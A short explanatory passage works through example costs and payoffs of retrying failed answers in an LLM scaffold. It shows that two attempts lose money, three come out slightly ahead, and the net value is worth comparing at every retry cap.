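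Suppose the scaffold retries only failures, each attempt costs $1, and a correct answer is worth $20. For 1,000 questions, the second attempt costs $652 and adds answers worth $460, a loss of $192. The third costs $629 and adds answers worth $840, a gain of $211. Two attempts are therefore worse than one, but three are $19 better than one. The gains are small, so this pattern may be noise. Still, a developer capping a reflective loop should compare total value minus total cost at every cap, since stopping at the first unprofitable attempt could miss a better cap.
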